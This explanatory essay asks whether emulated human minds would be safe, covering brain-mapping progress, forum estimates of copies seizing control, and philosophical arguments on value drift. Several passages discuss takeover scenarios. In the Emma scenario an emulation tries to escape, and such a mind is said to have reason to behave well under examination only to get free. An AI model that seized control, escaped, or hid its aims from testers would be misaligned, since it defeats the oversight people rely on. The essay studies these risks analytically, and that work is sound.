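# Would emulated people be safe agents? Copied minds, differing values and the risk of catastrophe

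## What an emulated person is and what "safe" would mean

An emulated person is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind closely enough to think and act as that person would. The technique is called whole brain emulation, and the programs are also known as "uploads" or, in the economist Robin Hanson's word, "ems". Nobody has made one. The idea still gets serious attention, partly because an emulation would be a machine intelligence copied from a known person, and some researchers hope that people could trust it more easily than one engineers had designed from scratch. Whether they could depends on how well the program preserves the person and how trustworthy that person was to begin with.

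The original is the biological person, and a copy is one running instance of the emulation. Copies start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ.

Making an emulation would require scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how laboratories attempt this with small animals. They chemically fix the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which others and at how many contact points (synapses). Modellers then add equations for how the neurons behave. In the simplest, a neuron builds up charge from incoming current, gradually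 leaks it, and fires and resets when the charge reaches a threshold. More detailed equations model the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers set the numbers in these equations using recordings from living brains, where these exist. They then run the model with a robotic or virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out commands. Because the scan destroys the brain, a person emulated this way could not check the copy afterwards.

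Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the causal processes inside the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Imitation learners, which learn to predict a person without any scan, are simulations in this sense.

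### Powers that the original lacks

A program runs as fast as its hardware allows. If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, or one year in under nine hours. If a human colleague took one minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait almost 17 subjective hours for the reply. A supervisory board that met every 30 days would meet once every 82 subjective years. This speed is an illustration, not a forecast. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even real-time simulation of a mammal's brain, with simplified neurons, strains the memory and internal connections of present computers.

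Copying multiplies the effect. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022), a paper sceptical of the whole enterprise, describes the usual plan as producing and storing human intelligence cheaply, then putting an enormous number of uploads to work on hard problems. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a million subjective years of work per calendar year. They would also begin with the same loyalties and blind spots, so a flaw in one would be present in all, and they would already know each other.

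An operator can also save an emulation's state and restore it later. A cautious operator could test a copy's safety by restarting it from the same moment a hundred times, offering it a different temptation each time and watching what it does. But a copy that had hidden a saved state could survive being deleted.

An emulation with access to its own parameters could also try to remove fatigue or strengthen a motive directly, and so could whoever owned the computer it ran on. People already alter their moods and drives with drugs, but more crudely. Such edits and competition among copies are both sources of value drift, a change in an emulation's aims away from those of its original.

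### Safe in what sense, and for whom

"Safe" combines three questions that can have different answers. Does the copy keep the original's values? Would it seize control, that is, take decisive power over the world against the wishes of those who held it? What would it do if it had control?

A perfect copy of an ambitious general keeps the general's values and may attempt a coup because of them. An emulation whose values were scrambled in copying might have no interest in power, or no chance to take it, and do little damage beyond doing its own work badly. Someone who would never plot against anybody could still end up in charge because governments and firms relied on a million tireless copies of that person, and nearly everything would then depend on what the person wanted. So evidence about how faithfully copying preserves values is not yet evidence about the risk of coups, and a person's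 record of never seizing power is weak evidence of how they would use it.

The most important outcome in these arguments is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have held. The loss has to be permanent. An emulation that ruled brutally for ten years and then lost power would have committed a terrible crime, but it would not have caused a catastrophe in this sense if societies recovered their former prospects. A mild and popular ruler who permanently closed off most of what humanity might have become would have caused one. Extinction is a matter of fact, but judging whether a surviving humanity has lost most of its future requires a standard of what makes a future good, and people hold different standards. One person might see a future of quiet religious devotion as the fulfilment of history, while another might see it as a waste. Differences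 in values therefore affect the chance of catastrophe through both what an emulation would do and what counts as a loss.

Whether an emulated person is safe also depends on who might be harmed. A faithful copy seems likely to be safe for the original, since it will pursue what the original cared about. For everyone else, safety depends on the original's character, and if the original was cruel, a more faithful copy is more dangerous. A copy could also behave decently towards the public but threaten its original, if some future scanning method left the original alive, because both would claim the same savings and the same marriage. Many human wants are about oneself, so a copy that thinks "I want to live well" wants this for itself rather than for the original.

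### What has to survive the copying

An emulation's values are harder to check than its skills or memories, which can be tested with tasks and questions. Values show up in choices, and the original never faced the choices that matter here, such as what to do with a million years of labour or the ability to outthink every supervisor. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the outputs of brain models on several scales, including how much of a personality emerges, whether the model behaves correctly in unfamiliar conditions, and whether it goes on learning for seconds, days or years. A useful engineer might need only middling scores on these scales. For values to carry over into a position of power, an emulation would seem to need the top score on each, meaning a whole personality that stays true to the original in unfamiliar conditions over years of learning.

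A wiring diagram probably cannot provide that by itself. Mandelbaum objects that it omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave without changing which neurons connect. Even in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, every neuron and synapse is subject to them, and they can switch an entire circuit on or off. The diagram also omits hormones, and testosterone, cortisol and serotonin all help to predict aggression. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or delusional, probably without changing the wiring at all. On this evidence, a copy made from wiring alone might keep much of what the original knew but get the temperament wrong, which would be worrying in an agent with great power.

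Mandelbaum goes further, with the one argument here that links consciousness directly to behaviour. Wanting something may partly involve feeling a certain way. If feeling depends on the particular biology of the brain, a program might have no desires, and without desires it might not have beliefs either. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody could reason with or motivate. The argument depends on a biological theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum treats as a serious possibility but not as established. Two leading rival theories define consciousness by the job a mental state does, and they give no reason to expect an emulation to lose its desires. An emulation with no motives would do nothing, so its makers would notice at once. They could much more easily miss one that had all of its original's motives at slightly the wrong strengths.

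In the comments under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay on the fruit fly work described below, a reader asked roughly whether values would fail before abilities as an emulation became less exact. Nobody there had an answer. Other readers disagreed about how much error a brain could tolerate. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them, round off their numbers or inject noise, and biological networks evolved in even noisier conditions. Another replied that this tolerance covers many small independent errors, but that an error pushing the whole brain the same way is different, since a minute quantity of LSD is enough to put the brain in another state. The reply seems stronger where values are concerned, because neuromodulators act across whole circuits and a mistake about one of them would be an error of this second kind.

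### How far the work had come by late 2026

Complete wiring diagrams exist for the worm and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. They also found that no method had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual neurons. The best efforts had reached about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm.

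In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating beside a flickering image of its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, sugar on a virtual leg activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons, and activity spreads through the wiring. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, including a pair for steering and one for forward speed, and passes the commands to controllers already trained to move like a fly. The resulting movement changes what the body senses.

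The brain model behind this is respectable science, published in 2024 by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues. It takes the number of contacts between neurons from the map and applies the same threshold and timing to every cell, because nobody can measure these for each cell. It predicted which neurons would lead a fly to extend its proboscis at the taste of sugar. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that experimenters then activated those neurons in living flies, and that some predictions held while others failed. The predictions that held show that wiring does carry information about behaviour.

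The video is much weaker evidence. As *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out, one could throw away the brain model, substitute a short rule (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) and get a very similar film. Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, complained that the company had ignored his advice not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

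Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the point by experiment. They connected the worm's 302-neuron wiring diagram to a virtual fly body. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The hybrid walked like a real fly. Only the added network learned, and the researchers argue that a randomly wired "brain" could have worked equally well. The journal's editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses. Shiu largely accepted the criticism of Eon's fly, and told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

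This matters for people too. If modellers fill the gaps in a human scan with trained components, a convincing copy could be courteous because of the training. Testing its behaviour in ordinary conditions would not reveal whether the courtesy came from the training or from the person scanned.

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a finished map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons (Leong 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). It includes the nerve cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements and which Eon's fly lacked. Within days hobbyists had connected the map to Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full path from sensation to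 movement, and the Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

Eon says its fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal state. For this report, those gaps matter more than what the fly can do. A real fly's response to sugar depends on its hunger and mating state, which are the nearest things it has to wants.

The mapping of mammalian brains is a long way behind. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is about 0.2 percent of the brain and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so cells. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 100 billion or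 so neurons in a human brain would still cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Sandberg estimated in 2014 that emulation had an even chance of arriving by 2064.

Money and better software could make the wiring diagram feasible. Recording neural activity is harder because researchers have to do it while the brain is alive, whereas they can store slices of a dead brain and image them later. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer from structure how each cell responds to its inputs and to the chemicals around it, and researchers cannot yet do that reliably even in a fly.

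## Thought experiments about a randomly chosen person copied a billion times

No human emulation exists to study, so people can only imagine what one would do with great power. One participant in an online discussion of AI risk imagined picking a modern American at random, emulating that person, making a billion copies and running them at a thousand times human speed. The copies do every sort of job in the economy, and an automatic process similar to neural network training makes them a little more competent each week. After a few years they more or less run the world on behalf of the companies and governments that created them. They could take the rest of the power without much trouble and remake the world as they pleased. They have certainly thought of this, because they can see other people worrying about it.

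A billion copies running at a thousand times human speed would live through a trillion subjective years in each calendar year, more than a hundred times the total for everyone alive today.

The proposer then varied whose mind was copied. A random human from the past 10,000 years would probably hold values that clash with modern ones. An intelligent octopus from an alternate Earth would not be human, but it would still be an animal that evolved among predators and prey. An artificial neural network would not have even that in common with us. For each mind, the proposer estimated the probability that the copies would seize control and the probability that a catastrophe would result.

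| Mind | Seizure of control | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, given seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random modern American | 90% | 15% | about 17% |
| Random human of the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% | about 26% |
| Intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% | about 77% |
| Artificial neural network | 98% | 95% | about 97% |

The last column, which is not the proposer's, divides the chance of catastrophe by the chance of seizure. This is correct only if a catastrophe requires a seizure. It might not, since a billion obedient copies could build a terrible weapon for a government that ordered one. This possibility matters quite a lot for the American. Suppose catastrophe has a 50 percent chance in the 10 percent of cases where the copies never take over. Those cases account for 5 of the 15 percentage points, so the risk given a seizure drops to 10 in 90, or about 11 percent. For the neural network, seizure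 is so close to certain that no such assumption changes the result by more than about two percentage points.

These are one person's gut estimates, and the proposer presented them that way. Ratios between them are no more reliable than the estimates themselves, and the difference between 96 and 98 is not meaningful. The overall pattern is more interesting, because the proposer thinks copies of an ordinary American would be almost as likely to take over as an alien machine, but that their rule would be much less dangerous for everyone else. From the top of the table to the bottom, the chance of a takeover rises by 8 points, while the chance of catastrophe rises more than sixfold.

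The 17 percent figure for the American could mean that about one American in six would ruin the future and the rest would not, or that any American would have about a one-in-six chance of ruining it, depending on how those few years went. The proposer's figures fit both readings. Choosing the right person could remove most of the risk under the first reading, but almost none under the second. Either way, the billion copies do not average anything out, because they are a single draw from the population.

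The story also doesn't isolate the effect of the American's values. Over three calendar years at a thousand times human speed, the emulations live through 3,000 subjective years and about 150 weekly rounds of optimisation. How much this would change a person is a separate question, but the emulations that finally decide whether to seize control are no longer faithful to the person originally chosen.

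### Would the copies take control?

Ninety percent looks high, because most people do not plot against anybody. Another participant in the discussion made the point with a deliberately bad argument that every human will seek power and try to exterminate all the others, because every human pursues some objective and power helps with any objective. This has the same form as a familiar argument about AI, and it predicts human behaviour very badly. The same participant offered an equally bad argument for optimism, that humans will share their objectives and never fight because they grow up in very similar environments.

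Someone objected that humans leave each other alive only because their abilities are so similar, and that a tenfold gap would lead to mass death. The participant with the bad arguments agreed that this was a major reason, but replied that people who really sought power would grab it whenever they could get away with it. People sometimes do, but often they don't, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that a random American craves power. It is weaker evidence of how the same American would behave after years of holding most of the power. Experiments on power have some bearing on that question.

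But the copies could have a motive to take over the world even if the American they were copied from was not ambitious. One reply treated them as slaves and predicted that an enslaved human would take over the world, given the chance, to end the slavery. On this account, the 90 percent figure has little to do with greed or cruelty. The replier concluded that the story was poor evidence about AI, because even if it ended in disaster, the reasons would differ from the ones people usually worry about.

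The slavery reading also helps explain how the same person could answer 90 percent to one question and 15 percent to the other. Someone who takes over to gain their freedom then has what they wanted, and has no further reason to ruin the world. But the former owners know how to switch the copies off, and a freed captive who fears this might hold on to power, and use it harshly, to prevent it.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that mistreats an emulation called Emma while trying to make her safe. OpenMind creates Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. It then trains the muddled result, through the equivalent of millions of years of processing, until it thinks coherently. To make her safe, the engineers let Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world,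 and offer her what look like chances to copy herself, rewrite her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses wrongly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They induce stress, anxiety or fear alongside unwanted thoughts until the thoughts stop. They also keep returning her to her most productive states, which for a lot of bureaucratic work means she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice holiday.

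Emma goes through about 10 million subjective years of this in just under two calendar years before OpenMind lets customers use her under supervision. OpenMind then puts her copies through about 10 billion more subjective years to check whether they would conspire in groups.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma purely for use, destroys many of her instances, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. OpenMind cannot easily plead self-defence, because it created the danger itself. Their argument is a moral one, and they do not claim that the treatment gives Emma a reason to rebel.

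Emma's story still suggests that mistreatment would give her a motive to resist. She tries to escape, and security stops her. When the engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, her loyalty to human interests weakens, and they have to adjust her until it mostly holds. When she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief so that she will not fight back. The company would seem to have little reason to do this if mistreatment gave her no motive to resist. A randomly chosen American would have more of a motive than Emma, since he or she would remember having a home, a salary and a vote.

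A grievance also makes the tests less informative. Bradley and Saad note that a prisoner can have good reasons to follow a prison's rules without sharing its aims. An emulation that wants to get out has the same reasons to behave well under examination. The obvious precaution is to keep it unsure whether a situation is real, but this requires more deception, which would give it another grievance if it found out.

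The risk to everyone else doesn't depend much on whether Emma is conscious. If the program reproduces what its original would do in captivity, it will try to escape whether or not it feels anything. Whether she is conscious matters far more in judging if OpenMind is wronging her. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's.

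### Could training make the copies content?

The person who predicted a slave revolt also thought it might be avoided. The weekly optimisation would plausibly make the copies enjoy their jobs, because workers who enjoy a job are probably better at it, and contented copies would probably not seize power. The proposer agreed that this was a reason for hope, provided that the copies became content before they were clever and powerful enough to rebel. Nothing guarantees that order, because the same process improves both their abilities and their mood, and an employer can measure their output more easily than whether their contentment is sincere.

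Philosophers have considered whether it would be acceptable to create willing servants. Steve Petersen imagined the "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people who want above all to serve. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data. Bradley and Saad argue that neither example would excuse OpenMind, because it cannot build Emma willing from the start and has to make her willing by methods she would have refused. If she consents afterwards, her consent is a product of the process it is supposed to justify.

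They also say that a person ought to be free to reflect on her values and change them. They intend this as an ethical point, but it also counts against contentment as a safety measure, because Emma might come to object to her situation if she reflected on her values. OpenMind deals with this by training her to dislike thinking about her values at all. That might work, but the company would then be relying on workers who are content only as long as they never ask themselves why. Those workers would also be unable to notice if the training had distorted something else they cared about.

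The more obvious remedy would be to treat emulations better. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, expects them to have ordinary human desires and to be upset at being slaves or second-class citizens. He therefore wants them to have human rights, but with all copies of a person sharing the one vote and one set of rights that the original had. This restriction is sensible if people could otherwise win elections by buying computers to run more copies.

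A billion copies of a randomly chosen American would do most of the world's work, and they would probably resent having only one vote between them. But if each copy had a vote, they could outvote the whole United States several times over and take control legally. It is unclear whether any arrangement would seem fair to both the copies and everyone else.

In the comments under the essay, Dearnaley argued that a technically advanced society has to be fairly equal, because even a few disaffected people with the right skills could cause massive damage. A reader replied that operators could switch off emulations that made trouble, or copy them less often. That might help with many different people, but when every worker is a copy of the same person, a complaint that leads one to make trouble is likely to occur to the rest, and switching them all off would shut down the entire economy.

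### Would they spare everyone else?

The proposer based the figures for catastrophe on a general impression of history, including conquests, genocides, coups and purges, but also gentrification, cigarettes designed to be addictive and the way humans treat animals. The proposer thinks that when one group has all the power over another, the weaker group usually does much worse than it would as an equal, and that the outcome gets worse the more their values differ. Differences between human groups have been large enough to lead to genocide, which the proposer considers equivalent to an existential catastrophe.

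The impression is fair, but there is a problem with applying it to the American copies. Past conquerors generally wanted something their victims had, such as land or labour, and had reason to fear that the victims would fight back. Copies who could do a trillion years of labour each year would have little need for anyone else's labour and little to fear from other people.

Another participant replied by reversing the octopus case. In this version, you are the human, and your copies run a planet of intelligent octopuses. You would have no need to exterminate them, since you would be far too powerful for them to threaten, and you could leave them alone. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so letting the octopuses keep one would mean giving up at most a hundred-billionth of it. The participant likened refusing them that star to wiping out all the wildlife on Earth to gain a penny. If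 you would spare the octopuses, then by symmetry an octopus in your position should spare us, unless octopus psychology is special in some way.

The proposer thought the human's psychology was special, since a person who would leave the octopuses alone probably comes from a culture that prizes tolerance of other ways of life. Plenty of other humans might not leave them alone, and there is no particular reason to expect octopus culture to value tolerance. The replier answered that sparing a civilisation requires only minimal compassion when it takes almost no sacrifice, and that nothing remotely like a person would refuse on reflection. When the proposer asked for evidence, the replier called the idea a hunch and doubted that anyone could justify it much more clearly.

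A ruler spares others if it values their survival more than the resources it would give up to spare them. If that is only a hundred-billionth of a galaxy, the ruler needs to care only slightly, but it does have to care. A random American very probably cares enough about strangers to spare them, so outright extinction probably accounts for little of the American's 17 percent. Nobody knows whether the octopus would care enough. Living octopuses are mostly solitary, which suggests it might not, although a species that built a civilisation would presumably have had to become sociable. The symmetry argument assumes that the octopus has some kindness towards other species, which is the point in dispute.

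Even if great power makes kindness easy, that does not help with a ruler who wants others to suffer, since it makes cruelty easy too. In a separate discussion, a sceptic about emulation recalled preachers who had seemed suspiciously pleased that Hell exists, and feared that someone would rebuild it and start sending people there. That possibility seems a good reason to rate a random human from the past 10,000 years as more dangerous than a modern American. For many people in that period, killing heretics or enslaving captives was an ordinary part of law or religion.

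The proposer's main counterexample was factory farming. Humans could make concessions that would matter a great deal to farm animals, but mostly don't. The replier answered that the issue troubles people, that money goes towards protecting wildlife, and that such efforts succeed more often as they get cheaper. If one person could save a species by paying a penny, the replier argued, no species would ever go extinct. Bradley and Saad compare compensating an emulation for its suffering with raising free-range meat, and note that many people seem to prefer cheaper, less humane meat, which fits this reply. So people may well have some kindness towards animals, but not enough to pay the higher price.

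But the price of treating animals well is often quite low. Better conditions for a hen add a modest amount to the cost of a box of eggs, and many shoppers who could easily afford it buy the cheaper box. So people probably show animals some care, but not much. An agent could also treat a species appallingly without exterminating it, as humans do in factory farming. Chickens are about the most numerous birds on Earth because humans find them useful.

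Sparing humanity would not necessarily prevent a catastrophe either. The replier accepted that the future would not be devoted entirely to the octopuses' welfare, and that their rulers might reasonably supervise them to stop them from building dangerous AI or torturing simulated minds. Humans in that position would survive, perhaps comfortably, on one planet under a guardian who controlled the remaining hundred billion stars. Whether that is a permanent and drastic loss depends on what the guardian does with those stars, and on whether small differences in values add up to a large loss over a very long time, which people also dispute. The reply is therefore mainly a reason to lower the part of the estimates that comes from extinction, and the proposer never stated how large that part was.

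Dearnaley firmly rejects the related hope that a digital dictator would be satisfied with a virtual palace, food and servants, which would take almost no resources to provide. People also want security, admiration, nice things for their relatives and the power to make others behave as they think others should. A dictator cannot get all of this in private. Leaving humanity alone would require such a ruler to give up very few stars but a lot of obedience. At least with a human in charge, this desire for control over other people is a more serious problem than factory farming for the idea that a ruler would spare humanity because doing so would take few resources.

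Dearnaley adds that dictators almost never retire, because they have made so many enemies that giving up power is no longer safe. This argument applies less well to the copies. If their advantage were as overwhelming as in the story, they could step back without fear, just as the human on the octopus planet could. Otherwise, they would have enemies to worry about, and mercy would become risky. Both arguments depend on how secure the copies would feel, and a faithful copy of a nervous person might not feel secure however large its advantage.

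The participant who argued that mercy would take little effort would not always have put the neural network's figure near 97 percent. To this participant, a language model that learned from human writing seemed person-like enough to spare a civilisation, and the danger lay in ingenious engineering that made a system more alien. The same worry applies to the American, who goes through a round of automatic optimisation every week.

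### Safe for the original, or for everyone else?

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley says that emulations of humans are "not aligned", "not even the best of them". An advocate of emulation as the route to safe AI appears to hold the opposite view, and has expressed it as two definitions.

"Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and the advocate is confident that it is true. On this view, an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person, given a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, would try to remove dangers to the original. If it became the sole power in the world, it would guard the original carefully and give her privileges that improved her life. It would not want anyone to take her apart for her atoms, and if an improved successor to it did so, that would be the emulation's mistake. The advocate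 allows that incompetent handling could make the emulation stop caring, for example if someone ran it ten thousand times faster than everything around it until it went mad.

"Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting purely for what the original wanted before the scan, with no special concern for itself. The advocate thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others. The emulation would have to be unusually sentimental about its original. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. Even without torture, the two would slowly drift apart, because the emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what she currently wanted. The advocate expects that in most circumstances strong sufficiency would eventually decay into weak sufficiency, or sometimes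 into something worse.

The support for this is mostly introspective. The advocate does not expect to scheme against the original after being copied, feels protective towards the self of ten or fifteen years ago, and finds it hard to imagine hating a past self enough to kill him or let him be killed. One reader replied that after hundreds of years of changing values, a future self could easily horrify the present one. The advocate's feeling seems a fair guide over ten or fifteen years, but the copies in the thought experiment would be some 3,000 years older than the original, and nobody knows from experience how they would feel about a self that distant.

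Dearnaley is concerned for everyone except the person who was copied. He thinks people confuse having human desires, which Stalin had, with caring about other people's desires. We call it love when someone cares about another person's wants as an aligned agent should, and people do not feel it for most of the human race. By his standard, an aligned agent would have no selfish desires, would preserve itself only to go on helping, and would want only what was best for everybody it served. Even excellent parents fall short of that, and he compares such an agent to an angel.

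So the two writers could both be right, because an emulation of Stalin could have looked after the original Stalin and terrified everybody else. The advocate rejects the idea of "human values" that everyone shares, and never claims that a typical emulation would be a saint. They claim only that one agent can be aligned with one person, which Dearnaley's essay does not deny.

If emulations of the random American wanted their original to live well, they would presumably preserve her family, her friends and enough of society for her to enjoy, which would give other people some protection. But the original will die within decades unless the copies find a way to prevent it, and existing scanning methods destroy the brain, so there would be no original to protect. Any kindness toward the rest of humanity would then have to come from the copies' feelings about humanity itself.

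Dearnaley, however, moves rather quickly from "not an angel" to disaster. He concedes that, apart from a few percent who are psychopaths, humans have a conscience, a sense of fairness and a fondness for kittens, and that they are generally less badly misaligned than a machine that cares only about making paperclips. A person can be far from a saint and still leave other people in peace. He observes that hardly any autocrats have been well aligned with their citizens' wellbeing, but also notes that autocrats may be a biased sample. They wanted the role, while the American in the thought experiment is chosen at random.

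The rest of his argument concerns competition between uploads. If a decent person uploads early and raises their IQ to 1,000, but someone with Stalin's morals reaches 10,000, the decent person loses along with everyone else, including most other uploads. He therefore thinks doom is more likely from uploading without aligned AI than from AI without uploading. In his view, the only practical remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload.

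The advocate would emulate more than ten different people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be sociopaths, the advocate expects the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Dearnaley disagrees. He thinks this works only among people of roughly similar ability, and that once intelligence differs by more than a factor of two or three, the smartest will take massive advantage of the rest. No minds that far apart have ever existed, so neither he nor the advocate has evidence from such a case.

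A billion copies of a single American would avoid the race that worries Dearnaley, at least at first, because there would be no rival upload to overtake them. They would also lack the advocate's safeguard, because nobody else would be powerful enough to restrain them. One reader of *3. Uploading* suggested a different safeguard. If AI alignment proved too hard, researchers could use complete read and write access to an emulated human's brain to edit, monitor and experiment on it until it was safer than a poorly understood neural network. The reader admitted that this was dystopian but would accept it to save humanity. This treatment closely resembles what OpenMind does to Emma, and it would give an ordinary person a reason to want control that they might not otherwise have had.

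## Whether small differences in values matter after long reflection

If the copies took control and spared everyone alive, they would still have most of a galaxy left over, and they could spend centuries deciding what to do with it. Their decision would come from their values on reflection, meaning what they would want after learning more and thinking longer, in ways they endorse. Two kind people who agree about nearly everything today might still disagree after such reflection, and some well-known arguments about AI imply that even a slight disagreement would be disastrous.

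The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, examines what those arguments imply about people. He takes most of the premises from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AI with the wrong values to kill everyone. In outline:

1. Some agent will gain enough power to decide the whole future, and will push it as hard as possible towards what that agent values.
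2. Value is fragile. If someone pushes that hard for values that are even slightly wrong, the resulting future contains almost nothing worthwhile.
3. People's values differ, and some of the differences would survive any amount of reflection.
4. So, by your standards, almost anyone else with that much power would ruin the future about as thoroughly as a machine that wanted only paperclips.
5. Your own values shift a little when you read a book or fall in love, so you could not trust your future self either.

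Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do far better than the paperclip machine. He takes seriously the premise that people would still differ after reflection, because nobody has made a proper case against it, but he is less sure that value is so fragile. He blames much of the trouble on the opening premise, since anyone looks frightening as the unchecked ruler of the galaxies. He adds that societies have mostly avoided testing how a given person would act with unchecked power.

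### How fragile value would have to be

Yudkowsky's examples are futures that keep almost everything people value and drop one thing. People who never got bored might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. People who didn't care about contact with reality might spend it inside machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If nobody cared about consciousness, the future could be full of thriving creatures that felt nothing.

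The closest Carlsmith has found to a general argument is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks something well stops tracking it once people aim at the measure itself. The extremal version applies this to searches over a very large space of options. Two people may rank familiar options almost identically, but someone with vast power can choose among all the ways to arrange matter. The arrangement one person ranks highest may be no better than a random one by the other's ranking, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing that anybody wants. Carlsmith notes that the argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the two rankings diverge.

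An invented example shows how much depends on the details. Ana and Ben each value ten things, and they share nine of them, including friendship, knowledge and music. Ana's tenth is exploring the real universe, while Ben's is living in imaginary worlds. On an ordinary salary they would lead similar lives. Now suppose each has sole control of 100 units of resources and spends them as well as possible by their own list, and Ana then rates Ben's future against the best she could have made herself.

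| How the ten things combine | What Ben does | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|
| They count equally and add up, with diminishing returns on each | Spends 10 units on each of his ten | 90% |
| They multiply, so that a zero anywhere makes the total zero | Spends 10 units on each of his ten | 0% |
| They add up without diminishing returns, and imaginary worlds give Ben the most value per unit | Spends all 100 on imaginary worlds | 0% |
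| They add up without diminishing returns, and friendship gives both of them the most value per unit | Spends all 100 on friendship | 100% |

They agree on nine things out of ten in every row, so we can learn very little from the amount of agreement alone. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, gives multiplication as one reason for thinking that a near-ideal future is fragile.

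Multiplication seems too harsh a model of most people's values, though. If Ana's values multiplied, she would have to regard a galaxy full of friendship and music as no better than empty space because nobody in it was exploring. Carlsmith dislikes machines that feed people illusions, but he would strongly prefer a universe of people blissfully plugged into them to one full of paperclips.

He also reports a doubt from the researcher Katja Grace. Faces are fragile in the same sense as Yudkowsky's examples, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave off the nose. Yudkowsky's examples delete a whole value, which small errors don't usually do.

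But sometimes one person lacks a value that another has. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of illusions. If they still accepted this after long reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be about as bad as the paperclip machine.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Ana and Ben might stop disagreeing if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. People's similar bodies, genes and brains may be enough to make their values converge, but nobody has shown that they are.

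People who have already tried to make their values systematic give little reason to expect that reflection leads to agreement. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Likewise, every moral system approves of charity and condemns stealing from the poor, but the systems diverge at the extremes. Alexander jokes that utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious would sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

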